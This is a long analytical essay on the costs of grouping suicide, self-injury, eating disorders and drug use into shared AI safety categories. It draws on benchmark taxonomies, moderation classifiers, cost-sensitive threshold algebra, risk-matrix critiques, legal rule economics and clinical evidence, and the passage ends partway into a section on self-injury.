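# The costs of grouping distinct risks in one safety category

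## What does it mean to treat different risks as one safety category?

AI developers, testing organisations and lawmakers sort the harms that AI systems might cause or assist into groups, because they can't write a separate rule for every possible message. A safety category is a named group of harms that a system detects, measures or answers under one rule. Common examples are "suicide and self-harm" and "indiscriminate weapons". The full list of categories that a developer, a benchmark or a law uses is its taxonomy.

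Suppose three people write to the same chatbot. A woman says she has been thinking about ending her life. A teenage boy asks how to hide from his parents that he skips meals. A student plans to take a pill at a party in two hours and asks whether it is safe with alcohol. The chatbot tells all three that it is sorry they are going through this and gives them the number of a crisis line.

Whoever wrote that message probably had the suicidal woman in mind. The boy may see his eating as progress towards a goal rather than an illness, and the student asked a factual question and has a deadline. But a single rule is simple to write and check, and it may catch someone in danger whom a more specific rule would miss. Pooling means handling several harms under one rule, and separating means giving each harm its own rule.

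### From a list of harms to a score

A category passes through roughly seven stages inside a safety system, and pooling can happen at any of them.

Different risks become one safety category when a taxonomy lists them under a single heading. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), an early design paper from an industry association that builds standard tests for AI, gives the usual reasons for having a taxonomy, which are that it lets people analyse hazards systematically and talk about them clearly. The designers also tried to make their categories mutually exclusive, so that each test prompt would belong to only one.

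A category needs a written policy to define which cases count, because its name settles little. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the policy for the full version of the MLCommons benchmark. Under that policy, a chatbot may describe suicide or give information about it, but its answer breaks the rule if it enables, encourages or endorses an act of intentional self-harm.

People then apply the policy to examples, and their labels become training data. A distinction can disappear at this step without anyone deciding to drop it. If labellers give the same label to a message about purging and a message about an overdose, a system trained on those labels has little basis for telling the two apart.

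A classifier is a system that automatically assesses whether a message or an answer falls in a category. OpenAI offers developers a free one that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category.

Someone must also choose a decision threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which the system intervenes. A threshold of 0.2 will produce many false positives, which are unnecessary interventions on ordinary messages. Raising it to 0.9 reduces false positives but increases false negatives, which are harmful cases the system misses. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibrating as it upgrades the underlying model.

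After detecting a case, a system must still choose how to respond. It can refuse, use a fallback (pass the flagged request to a less capable model), show a helpline number, ask a question back, or answer in a way that takes the risk into account. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, a study of chatbots and eating disorders, define a refusal as a flat decline with no real engagement with the request. Good detection does not guarantee a good response. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Some responses also suit only one harm. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, described a ChatGPT feature meant to connect people at risk of suicide with someone they trust.

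Finally, grouping affects the results that outsiders see. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists a grade from Poor to Excellent for each system, both overall and for each hazard category. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the official test has 1,000 prompts per category, and the companies that supplied them had to spread them evenly over the categories and over two kinds of user. The suppliers' criteria did not require an even spread over suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, which share a category. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts in that category concerned disordered eating. A chatbot could fail half of those, pass everything else, and have a violation rate of only 5 per cent for the category.

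### Pooled in one place, separate in another

A safety category's title is a poor guide to how similarly a system treats the risks it names. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy for Facebook and Instagram, which governs posts rather than chatbot answers, treats the three harms alike in some respects. If a user admits to any of them, Meta offers support resources and hides the post from people under 18. Other rules apply to only one harm. Meta removes instructions for extreme weight loss, and it removes pictures that focus on ribs, collar bones or hollow cheeks when they appear with terms associated with eating disorders. When someone announces a suicide attempt on a livestream, Meta leaves the stream running for as long as possible because experts advise that this gives friends and family more time to call for help. It cuts the stream when the threat turns into an attempt.

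One policy therefore contains several responses. Meta's published results leave out most of that detail, because its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* treats suicide, self-injury and eating disorders as a single policy area.

The policy's change log also shows that Meta separated eating disorders from self-injury in its definitions with little change to its rules. Meta used to define self-injury as "intentional and direct injuring of the body, including self-mutilation and eating disorders", and later gave eating disorders their own category. The list of forbidden content had already named eating disorders on a separate line, and it looked nearly the same after the change.

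Conversely, a company could build excellent separate detectors for suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and drug use, but connect all three to the same helpline message.

Grouping risks at an early stage limits how later stages can treat them. OpenAI's classifier has three self-harm categories: content that promotes or depicts self-harm, statements of the speaker's own intent, and instructions and encouragement. Each definition names suicide, cutting and eating disorders. A developer can therefore set different thresholds for intent and instructions, but not for suicide and eating disorders, because each category gives a single score that covers both. Separating them would require a second classifier or a chatbot that infers the difference from the message.

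This merging also limits what anyone can know about accuracy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a separate score for how well the classifier finds true cases without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The scores are 0.841 for the general self-harm category, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. Nobody can work out from these scores how well the classifier does on eating disorders alone.

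### How published taxonomies draw the lines

The MLCommons list matters more than most because other people build on it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives twelve hazard categories for version 1.1, the same number as in version 1.0. As Ghosh and colleagues define it, "Suicide and Self-Harm" covers suicide, self-injury such as cutting, and disordered eating. The definition depends on intention, so a chatbot may help with risky acts "for which self-harm is not the desired result", such as smoking and extreme sports. That test works for suicide and cutting but fits disordered eating less well, since a person who restricts food often wants to be thinner and does not think of the result as harm. Labellers still have to count disordered eating because the definition names it.

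Drug use falls under a different category, "Nonviolent Crimes", along with fraud, arson and hacking. The definition mentions unlawfully creating or using regulated substances, so a rule about crime would apply to the student with the pill. Advice on how to take the drug less dangerously is what health workers call harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour safer without requiring that it stop. A labeller applying a rule against "enabling" drug crimes might well mark such advice as a violation.

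This grouping has already spread from a test to a detector. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a classifier that other developers can download and run, with categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy. Its self-harm category, reproduced in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), lists the same three members in the same order. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how developers can replace the category descriptions with their own, which would let them list "suicide" and "disordered eating" separately. But a model trained with the two pooled may not separate them reliably on request, so a developer would have to test it.

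Taxonomies for children's products group risks differently. KORA, a benchmark for how AI systems treat children and teenagers, puts self-harm and eating disorders together and groups drugs with gambling and hacking. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, separates them in its list of "red lines", failures that could do a child extreme and often irreversible damage.

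| Taxonomy | Suicide and self-injury | Eating disorders | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues (AILuminate) | Suicide and Self-Harm | Suicide and Self-Harm | Nonviolent Crimes |
| OpenAI (moderation) | Three self-harm categories | The same three | No category names it |
| Meta (platform rules) | Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders | The same policy, with some rules of its own | Outside this policy |
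| KORA | Self-Harm & Eating Disorders | Self-Harm & Eating Disorders | Regulated & Illegal Activities |
| Common Sense Media | One red line | Its own red line | Its own red line |

The practice of grouping eating disorders with suicide dates back to at least 2023, when *SimpleSafetyTests*, a small test suite for language models, made "Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorders" one of its five harm areas.

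Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, object that many taxonomies file eating disorders under a general "self-harm" label, which makes it difficult to tell how well safeguards work for eating disorders in particular. Their main example is the early MLCommons benchmark, which they criticise for leaving out dieting advice and negative body image, both well-documented risk factors. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders, and drew up a taxonomy of seven ways generative AI can make such disorders worse, from giving generalised health advice to helping someone conceal symptoms. However, they accept that light restrictions can be right where the risks are limited, because free expression and access to information matter too.

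The exclusion in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* was a bit narrower than "dieting advice" suggests. The table of hazards put disordered eating out of scope when it "does not result in serious harm", with fad diets as the example, and also excluded negative body image and body dissatisfaction. I think the narrower wording has its own problem, because whether a diet ends in serious harm depends on the person and the following months, and a chatbot has to answer before then.

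The early paper also planned to move unintended harm to a category called "Specialized Advice" in version 1.0. Ghosh and colleagues explain that in that version, medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and labellers do not check whether it is accurate. Wang and colleagues fail an answer that gives harmful advice even if it includes a disclaimer. The same strict meal plan, with a line about consulting a doctor, could therefore pass the MLCommons test and fail theirs. MLCommons would fail it only if a labeller recognised the plan as disordered eating and applied the self-harm rule.

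Work to improve a pooled category can also favour one of the risks in it. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project with psychiatry specialists from Stanford, who developed a way to grade prompts in the suicide and self-harm category by the level of suicidal thinking they show. MLCommons plans to use this grading in a future release. It should make the test more accurate for people like the suicidal woman, but a scale of suicidal thinking seems to measure the wrong thing for the boy who skips meals.

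His case illustrates a difficulty that extends well beyond mental health. Wang and colleagues took their test questions from an online eating-disorder forum, and a typical one, paraphrased, includes the line "How can I lose 20 lbs in a month?" From someone else, that would be an ordinary question about dieting. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* calls this the "dual use" problem and deals with it by leaving such prompts out. More generally, knowledge or work is called dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, as much of biology and computer security does.

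People in those fields also have to decide which risks to group. AILuminate puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in one category with high-yield explosives, and hacking in another with theft and drug crimes. Developers face the same choice when they set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. They can set one threshold for several kinds of weapon or a separate one for each.

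## How much does a shared threshold or response cost?

A developer who sets one threshold for several harms will intervene too often on some and too rarely on others. Simple algebra shows how large the resulting loss is, and sometimes shows that a shared threshold is better than separate ones.

### The rule for intervening

Suppose a system estimates that a message has probability p of leading to harm. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, such as leaving a student's ordinary question unanswered, and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

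Intervening goes wrong only when the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The best decision threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless intervention. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01, and the system should intervene when the chance of harm is at least one per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that traditional classifiers use 0.5 by default, which amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad.

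The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, still uses as the basis for an example. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15 per cent, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2 per cent. A single threshold for all fraud would be wrong for at least one of these payments.

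The costs need not be in money, and for a single harm only their ratio matters, because multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the threshold. But both must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that the cost table for a well-known bank-loan dataset broke this rule by counting forgone profit as a loss in one place and ignoring it in another. A safety team could make the same mistake by counting the value of a helpful answer twice, as a gain when the chatbot gives it and as a loss when it doesn't.

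The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If a classifier was trained on data that was half harmful and scores a message at 0.5, the right probability depends on how many messages about that subject are harmful in actual use. It is 0.05 if 5 per cent are harmful, and about 0.005 if 0.5 per cent are. Two harms in one category can therefore receive the same score when one is ten times as likely as the other. Elkan proved the general formula for correcting such scores, which assumes that harmful messages look the same in training and in use, and that harmless ones do too.

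### Two harms behind one threshold

In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 messages about harm A and 1,000 about harm B, and each message has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. For A, a false negative is a loss of 99 and a false positive is a loss of 1, so the best threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. For B, a false negative is a loss of 9 and a false positive is a loss of 3, perhaps because people with innocent questions about B need the answer more. The best threshold for B is therefore 3/12, or 0.25.

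Each group contains 50 harmful messages and 950 harmless ones. Intervening on every message in A costs 950, and ignoring them all costs 50 × 99 = 4,950. For B, intervening on every message costs 2,850, and ignoring them all costs 450.

| Policy | Cost from A | Cost from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on everything | 950 | 2,850 | 3,800 |
| Intervene on nothing | 4,950 | 450 | 5,400 |
| Intervene on A alone | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |

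A system that can't distinguish A from B has to choose between the first two rows. It should intervene on everything, at a total cost of 3,800, which is 2,400 more than with perfect sorting. The people who wrote about B bear all of that extra cost.

Real messages vary in their probability of harm, which limits the damage. Intervention isn't justified for either harm below 0.01 and is justified for both above 0.25, so in those ranges a shared threshold leads to the same decisions as separate ones. If A and B are equally common at every probability, the best shared threshold is (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 99 + 9), or about 0.036. The system then misses A messages between 0.01 and 0.036 and intervenes needlessly on B messages between 0.036 and 0.25. A better detector would make a shared threshold matter less by putting more messages close to 0 or 1 and fewer between 0.01 and 0.25.

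To choose a shared threshold well, a team must also judge how bad a mistake about A is compared with a mistake about B, which is easy to overlook. Setting A's own threshold only requires comparing the two possible mistakes about A. Suppose the team decides that both mistakes about B are ten times worse than it first assumed. B's own threshold stays at 0.25, but the best shared threshold rises to about 0.14. The system would then ignore every message in the example, including all those about A.

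The mix of messages also matters. With the original costs but only 100 messages about A and 1,900 about B, intervening on everything costs 5,510 and doing nothing costs 1,350. The best pooled policy is now to do nothing, which misses all five harmful cases of A. A team that tuned the shared threshold on total cost would reasonably choose this policy based on its own figures, even though it fails the people for whom a miss is worst.

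### How accurate the sorting has to be

No real system sorts perfectly, so suppose it mistakes A for B at rate e, and B for A at the same rate. When it treats an A message as B, it doesn't intervene, and the expected cost of that message rises from 0.95 to 4.95. When it treats a B message as A, it intervenes, and the expected cost rises from 0.45 to 2.85. Over 1,000 messages of each kind, the extra cost is 4,000e + 2,400e, or 6,400e.

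Separating therefore costs 1,400 + 6,400e, against 3,800 for pooling, so it costs less only if e is below 37.5 per cent. That standard is undemanding, although sorting by coin toss would fail to meet it and would cost 4,600.

If A is much worse, so that a missed case costs 999, intervening on everything still costs 3,800 and perfect sorting still costs 1,400. But each A message that the system mistakes for B now adds 49 to the expected cost, so the total extra cost is 51,400e and the limit on e falls to about 4.7 per cent. If a missed case of A costs 9,999, the limit is under 0.5 per cent.

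The worse one harm is, the more accurate the sorting must be before separate rules do better than a shared one. In this example, separation can reduce the total loss by at most 2,400, by not interfering with people who write about B. That limit stays the same as A becomes more severe, but each sorting error on A does more damage. A difference in severity therefore doesn't by itself justify separate rules. A developer that faces a severe harm and can't sort accurately may reasonably use one rule for both, and Anthropic's broad filter on biology is a real example.

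The calculation assumed that both kinds of confusion are equally common, but a developer can loosen the limit by tuning the sorter to treat doubtful messages as A. In the version where a missed A costs 999, a sorter with a 10 per cent error rate in both directions adds 5,140 and does worse than pooling. One that mistakes only 1 per cent of A for B, but half of B for A, adds 1,690 and does better than pooling, even though it makes more errors in total.

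A system can also act on probabilities instead of committing to a single label. Elkan's general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. In the example, this means intervening whenever the probability that a message concerns A is above 37.5 per cent, or above 4.7 per cent in the more severe version. These thresholds match the break-even error rates because, with equal numbers of A and B, a message labelled B has probability e of being A. If sorting were too inaccurate, a system that took its error rate into account would intervene on everything, and so would do no worse than pooling, apart from the cost of building the sorter. The main risk is that a system treats its labels as more accurate than they are.

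### A response that helps one group and hurts another

Up to this point a correct intervention has cost nothing, as if it removed the harm completely. Suppose instead that some cost, C_TP, remains after the system intervenes in a truly harmful case. The threshold becomes

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP).

If the intervention averts only a third of the harm in A, C_TP is 66 and the threshold rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. A less effective intervention therefore requires stronger evidence to justify the burden it places on everyone else.

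The shared response may also make matters worse. Suppose ignoring a harmful case of B costs 9, but giving the shared response costs 10 because the person gives up on the chatbot and goes ahead with less information. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.5, which no probability can reach. Elkan requires that acting on a true case cost less than missing it, calls this a "reasonableness" condition, and shows that when only this condition fails, the best policy is never to act.

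Better detection doesn't help here. With a perfect detector, the system would find all 50 harmful cases of B and give each the wrong response, for a total cost of 500. Ignoring them would have cost 450. A response that suited B and left a cost of 2 per case would reduce the total to 100.

The student from the first section who plans to take a pill with alcohol could be in this position. If a refusal and a helpline number don't change the plan, they only remove the chance of a useful answer. Whether they change the plan has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the algebra. But the algebra does imply that a team should check whether the response helps each group before spending a year improving its detector, since a better detector may make a bad response more reliable.

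### What an average conceals

Pooling can also hide the failures that would lead someone to fix the grouping. The chatbot in the first section's example failed half of the 100 eating-disorder prompts in a category of 1,000, but its overall failure rate still looked low. If it also failed 2 per cent of the other 900 prompts, it would have 68 failures in total, or 6.8 per cent.

Comparisons over time can mislead even more. If an update cuts failures on the 900 prompts to 0.5 per cent and raises them on the eating-disorder prompts to 60 per cent, the overall rate falls to about 6.5 per cent, and the developer would record an improvement even though the worse of the two problems had grown.

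The average also gives every failure equal weight. If the original 50 eating-disorder failures are each ten times as harmful as the other 18, they account for 500 of the 518 units of harm, and the overall rate gives almost no information about how much harm the failures cause.

### Unequal risks with the same rating

Engineers and health officials face this problem when they use a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of how often something happens and how bad it is into an overall rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. It can also give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls "range compression". A shared safety category has the same effect when it applies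 one rule to harms with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.25.

Ratings can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce leak would be rated negligible in severity and medium in overall risk, while the ten-pound leak would be rated a high risk. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the other.

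Risk matrix ratings are least reliable when the most severe events are also the rarest. Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, scores under 0.5 count as low, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both, so it gets a low rating, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 gets a medium rating because one score is high, but its risk is only 0.035. Cox concluded that for hazards like these, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

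Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on Canadian data about infections from blood transfusions, where the rarer infections tended to be more serious. The "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Every medium risk in the real data was larger than every low one, and the matrix rated a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They recommend using the matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them, whereas Krisper would abandon it for fully quantitative methods.

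The moderate view suits safety categories better, because a fully quantitative method needs costs and probabilities that are mostly guesses for AI harms. But Cox's compression result, the one relevant to pooling, held up on real data. Krisper describes a close parallel in a method that engineers use to study how products fail. A single severity scale from 1 to 10 covers annoyances as well as failures of secondary functions, main functions and safety. Engineers then multiply the severity rating by other ratings, although the numbers only show rank order.

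### What separation costs

Splitting a category also leaves less data for each part. A failure rate of 50 per cent measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Dividing those prompts among five narrower harms, with 20 each, widens the margin to about 22 points. Splitting also makes training harder. Ling and Sheng distinguish a class that is relatively rare, which a developer can correct for by resampling the data or changing how heavily errors count, from a class with too few examples for a classifier to learn from. Narrow categories of uncommon harms risk the second problem, while a pooled category lets the classifier learn whatever its members have in common.

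A small sample also makes it hard to know whether the sorting is good enough. If a sorter gets two out of 100 test messages about A wrong, its measured error rate is 2 per cent, which is below the 4.7 per cent limit, but its true error rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

More categories also mean more boundaries for people to disagree about. Cox warned that different users of a matrix may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Krisper gives the example of a car-safety standard that asks engineers how often drivers meet a situation. One level is "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next is once a month or more for an average driver, so it is unclear where something that happens every seven weeks belongs. Annotators have a similar but harder task when they must decide whether a message about not eating concerns an eating disorder, self-injury or ordinary dieting.

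Annotators' disagreement gives a rough measure of e. If two annotators choose between A and B, and each errs independently at rate e, they will disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the messages. An error rate of 4.7 per cent corresponds to disagreement on about 9 per cent. If annotators disagree much more often than that about a harm as severe as the one in the example, single labels are too unreliable to justify separate rules. This check misses errors caused by a shared misconception, because the annotators then agree on the wrong label.

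Every extra category gives the team another policy, threshold and test to maintain. The number of boundaries between categories also grows, from three with three categories to fifteen with six, though many pairs will rarely be confused. In the example, separation with a 10 per cent error rate saves 1,760. If maintaining the second rule costs more than that, the team should pool the two harms, however different they are.

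### The economics of detailed rules

Legal economists have studied how detailed a rule should be since at least Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) drew loosely on their classification to list what a rule's precision affects: how many people comply, how many cases the rule gets wrong, and what it costs to write and to apply.

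Diver's main example is when airline pilots should retire. A ban on flying after 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" fits the purpose better in principle, but people will interpret it differently. Tables covering factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to use. A pooled safety category resembles the age limit, and a long taxonomy with a policy for each harm resembles the tables.

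Diver observes that agreement gets harder to reach as more people with different values take part, so bodies with many members tend to prefer open-ended wording. An industry consortium that writes a benchmark may end up with broad categories partly for this reason. Diver also expects bright-line rules where officials must settle many cases, because they can spend little on each one. That argument is weaker for AI systems, since a classifier can apply a complicated rule to millions of messages at little extra cost, although writing the rule and agreeing on the labels remain expensive.

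Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, formally models the trade-off. More complex rules control behaviour better because they distinguish acts with different consequences, but they take more effort for people to understand and for courts to apply. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates this with pollution. If the law groups several pollutants together and sets one penalty based on their average harm, it deters too little of the worst pollution and too much of the mildest. Detailed rules are most useful when harms vary widely and information is easy to get. Those conditions correspond to the gap between the thresholds of A and B and to how easily A can be told from B, although the sorting example shows that wide variation also makes mistakes more harmful.

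Bad sorting also has different effects in courts and chatbots. Kaplow says that if courts assign acts to legal categories largely at random, people stop adjusting their behaviour to the distinction, so the result is much as if the law had never drawn it. In the chatbot example, random sorting is worse than no distinction, with a cost of 4,600 rather than 3,800. A court's categories matter mainly through what people expect before they act, whereas a chatbot's categories determine what help a person gets in that conversation.

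A broad rule doesn't always produce uniform treatment. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that a simple but uncertain legal standard can lead people to behave differently from one another in useful ways, partly because they interpret it in light of their own circumstances. A chatbot with one broad instruction might likewise adjust its answer to the person, but it can't do so if a fixed threshold triggers a fixed message. Detailed rules also have a political weakness. Mahoney and Sanchirico, in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, point out that a regulator who tailors a rule to one activity usually relies on the regulated parties for information, and they may use that reliance to get a rule that suits them. This argument for pooling, like several others, doesn't depend on error rates.

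Kaplow's work also suggests an easier way to sort cases, which is to ask people to report their own behaviour. This tends to be efficient when they know far more about it than the government does. A person writing to a chatbot often knows whether they are thinking about suicide or planning a diet, and the system can ask in one message. But Kaplow adds that finer distinctions lead some people to gather information only to decide how best to report what they do. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to learn which description of the request falls under the milder rule.

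## How do suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance use differ?

Harms A and B in the calculations above differed only in how serious the mistakes were. Suicide, self-injury, eating disorders and substance use differ in more basic ways. The people involved want different things, the danger develops at different speeds, and the same fact can protect one person and endanger another.

Clinical researchers often use "self-harm" for any intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whether or not the person meant to die. The table uses the narrower term "non-suicidal self-injury", which means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It describes typical cases, and there are many exceptions.

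| | Suicide | Non-suicidal self-injury | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To die, often with mixed feelings | Usually to relieve or control painful feelings | Often to control weight, shape or eating | Pleasure, relief, company, or avoiding withdrawal |
| Speed of danger | Minutes to days | Immediate injury, and a raised risk of suicide later | Often months or years, with sudden medical emergencies | Minutes for an overdose, hours or days for withdrawal, years for disease |
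| Does the person see a problem? | Often, but they may not want help | Often, but they may value the relief | Often not, and they may value the symptoms | Varies widely |
| Typical language | Wanting to die, hopelessness, being a burden, goodbyes | Urges, numbness, tension, relief | Goals and rules about food or the body, often phrased as health | Practical questions about effects, mixing or quitting |
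| Information that can harm | Methods and how lethal they are | Methods and graphic accounts of injuries | Weight-loss techniques, numerical targets, ordinary diet advice | Ways to intensify effects, or advice to quit suddenly when dependent |
| Information that can protect | Coping steps, people to contact, distance from means | Other ways to handle the feeling, care for wounds | Physical warning signs, and the fact that illness occurs at any weight | Dangerous combinations, signs of overdose, naloxone, safe withdrawal |
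| Referral | Crisis line or emergency services, then mental health care | Mental health care, with urgent help for serious wounds or suicidal intent | A doctor for a physical check, and an eating-disorder specialist | Emergency services or a poison centre, then addiction or primary care |

### Suicide

Suicide risk is highest soon after self-harm. *Acute-Phase Interventions After Self-Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) cites a suicide rate of about 439 per 100,000 people in the year after an episode, about 37 times the rate in the general population. The risk is about ten times as high in the first month as in the following eleven, so even a week's delay in getting help may be too long.

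But 439 in 100,000 is about one person in 230, so nearly everyone in this very high-risk group survives the year, and clinicians can't reliably identify those who won't. McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, note that clinicians rate most people who die by suicide as at no or low risk at their final contact. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* reports that recent guidelines advise against using risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in young people, and emphasise a full assessment and a safety plan instead. A classifier's score can prompt a chatbot to ask about suicide, but a low score is a poor reason to drop the subject.

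Asking directly about suicide is the usual first step, and the evidence doesn't support the common fear that asking makes suicidal thoughts or acts more likely. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) describes this fear among clinicians, researchers and ethics committees. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. Studies comparing people who were asked with people who weren't also found no significant effect on self-injury or distress. But the wording matters. McCabe and colleagues video-recorded 46 emergency-department assessments and analysed 55 exchanges about self-harm to learn which questions encourage people to disclose it and which deter them.

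The next step is often a safety plan, a short written list that a person makes with a clinician and uses in a crisis. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual parts: warning signs, things the person can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, contact details for professionals, and ways to limit access to lethal means.

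In six studies with 3,536 participants, adults who made a safety plan were 43 per cent less likely to attempt suicide or die by it than those given usual care or another control, which is one fewer person with suicidal behaviour for every 16 who made a plan. However, four of the six studies had a high risk of bias, and the effect on suicidal thoughts wasn't statistically significant. House (2022), a psychiatrist at Leeds, called the researchers who pooled these studies "too sanguine" in a letter titled *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*. House ended by warning that common sense makes safety planning tempting to support even though it may lack the power to change how people respond to distress.

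The evidence for young people is weaker still. Albaum and colleagues found ten studies, all American, and could pool only five. Safety planning was not associated with fewer suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. The trials are too small to prove that it fails, but the adult result may not apply to a 15-year-old.

Brief therapy and follow-up contacts, such as phone calls and postcards, have a larger evidence base. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials that measured repeat attempts and found an odds ratio of 0.72. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise attempt suicide again, that ratio implies about 15 would with the intervention. Correcting for possibly missing studies weakened the ratio to 0.84, which is compatible with no effect. However, this correction is unreliable when trials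 differ as much as these did.

Roncete and colleagues also found fewer suicides after more than a year among people who received brief contacts (odds ratio 0.34), and fewer at 6 to 12 months among people who received problem-solving therapy (odds ratio 0.45). Both estimates are compatible with no benefit in a new setting.

These interventions usually involved much more than a helpline number. The brief therapies that Homan and colleagues studied averaged about five sessions of 80 minutes, and the remote programmes averaged about four contacts. Even so, there was no reliable evidence that they got more people into mental health care. These findings don't show that a chatbot helps people by displaying a number once and ending the conversation.

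Limiting access to means of suicide gives a person time to reconsider and others time to intervene. *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide* describes this as especially useful against impulsive suicide. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews. The best of these on barriers at high places pooled 12 studies, in which deaths at the protected sites fell by about 91 per cent. Reviews of this subject reuse many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

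Some people may go elsewhere when a barrier blocks access to a site. One review found that deaths fell by 86 per cent at sites with barriers but rose by 44 per cent at nearby sites. Pesticide bans are a better test of whether people switch, because researchers have also measured suicides by all means combined. In the stronger studies, overall suicide rates fell by 7 to 45 per cent after a ban. Evidence on firearms is weaker, with small effects and poor data. All of this evidence concerns laws and structures that cover whole populations, so it supports putting distance between a person and a means, but doesn't measure what happens when a chatbot suggests doing so.

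Openness about suicide should not extend to details about methods. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) found that suicides rose by 13 per cent in the period after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) identifies responsible reporting as one of the four main approaches to preventing suicide at well-known sites, and media guidelines commonly tell journalists to leave out the method and location. The same caution makes sense for a chatbot, which, unlike a newspaper, can answer follow-up questions.

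### Non-suicidal self-injury

People who injure themselves without wanting to die are usually trying to change how they feel, so what looks like a suicide attempt may be a way of coping. *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury* (Taylor, Jomar and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of people's own reasons. Between 63 and 78 per cent said they did it to manage emotion, and between 33 and 56 per cent gave reasons involving other people, such as communicating distress.

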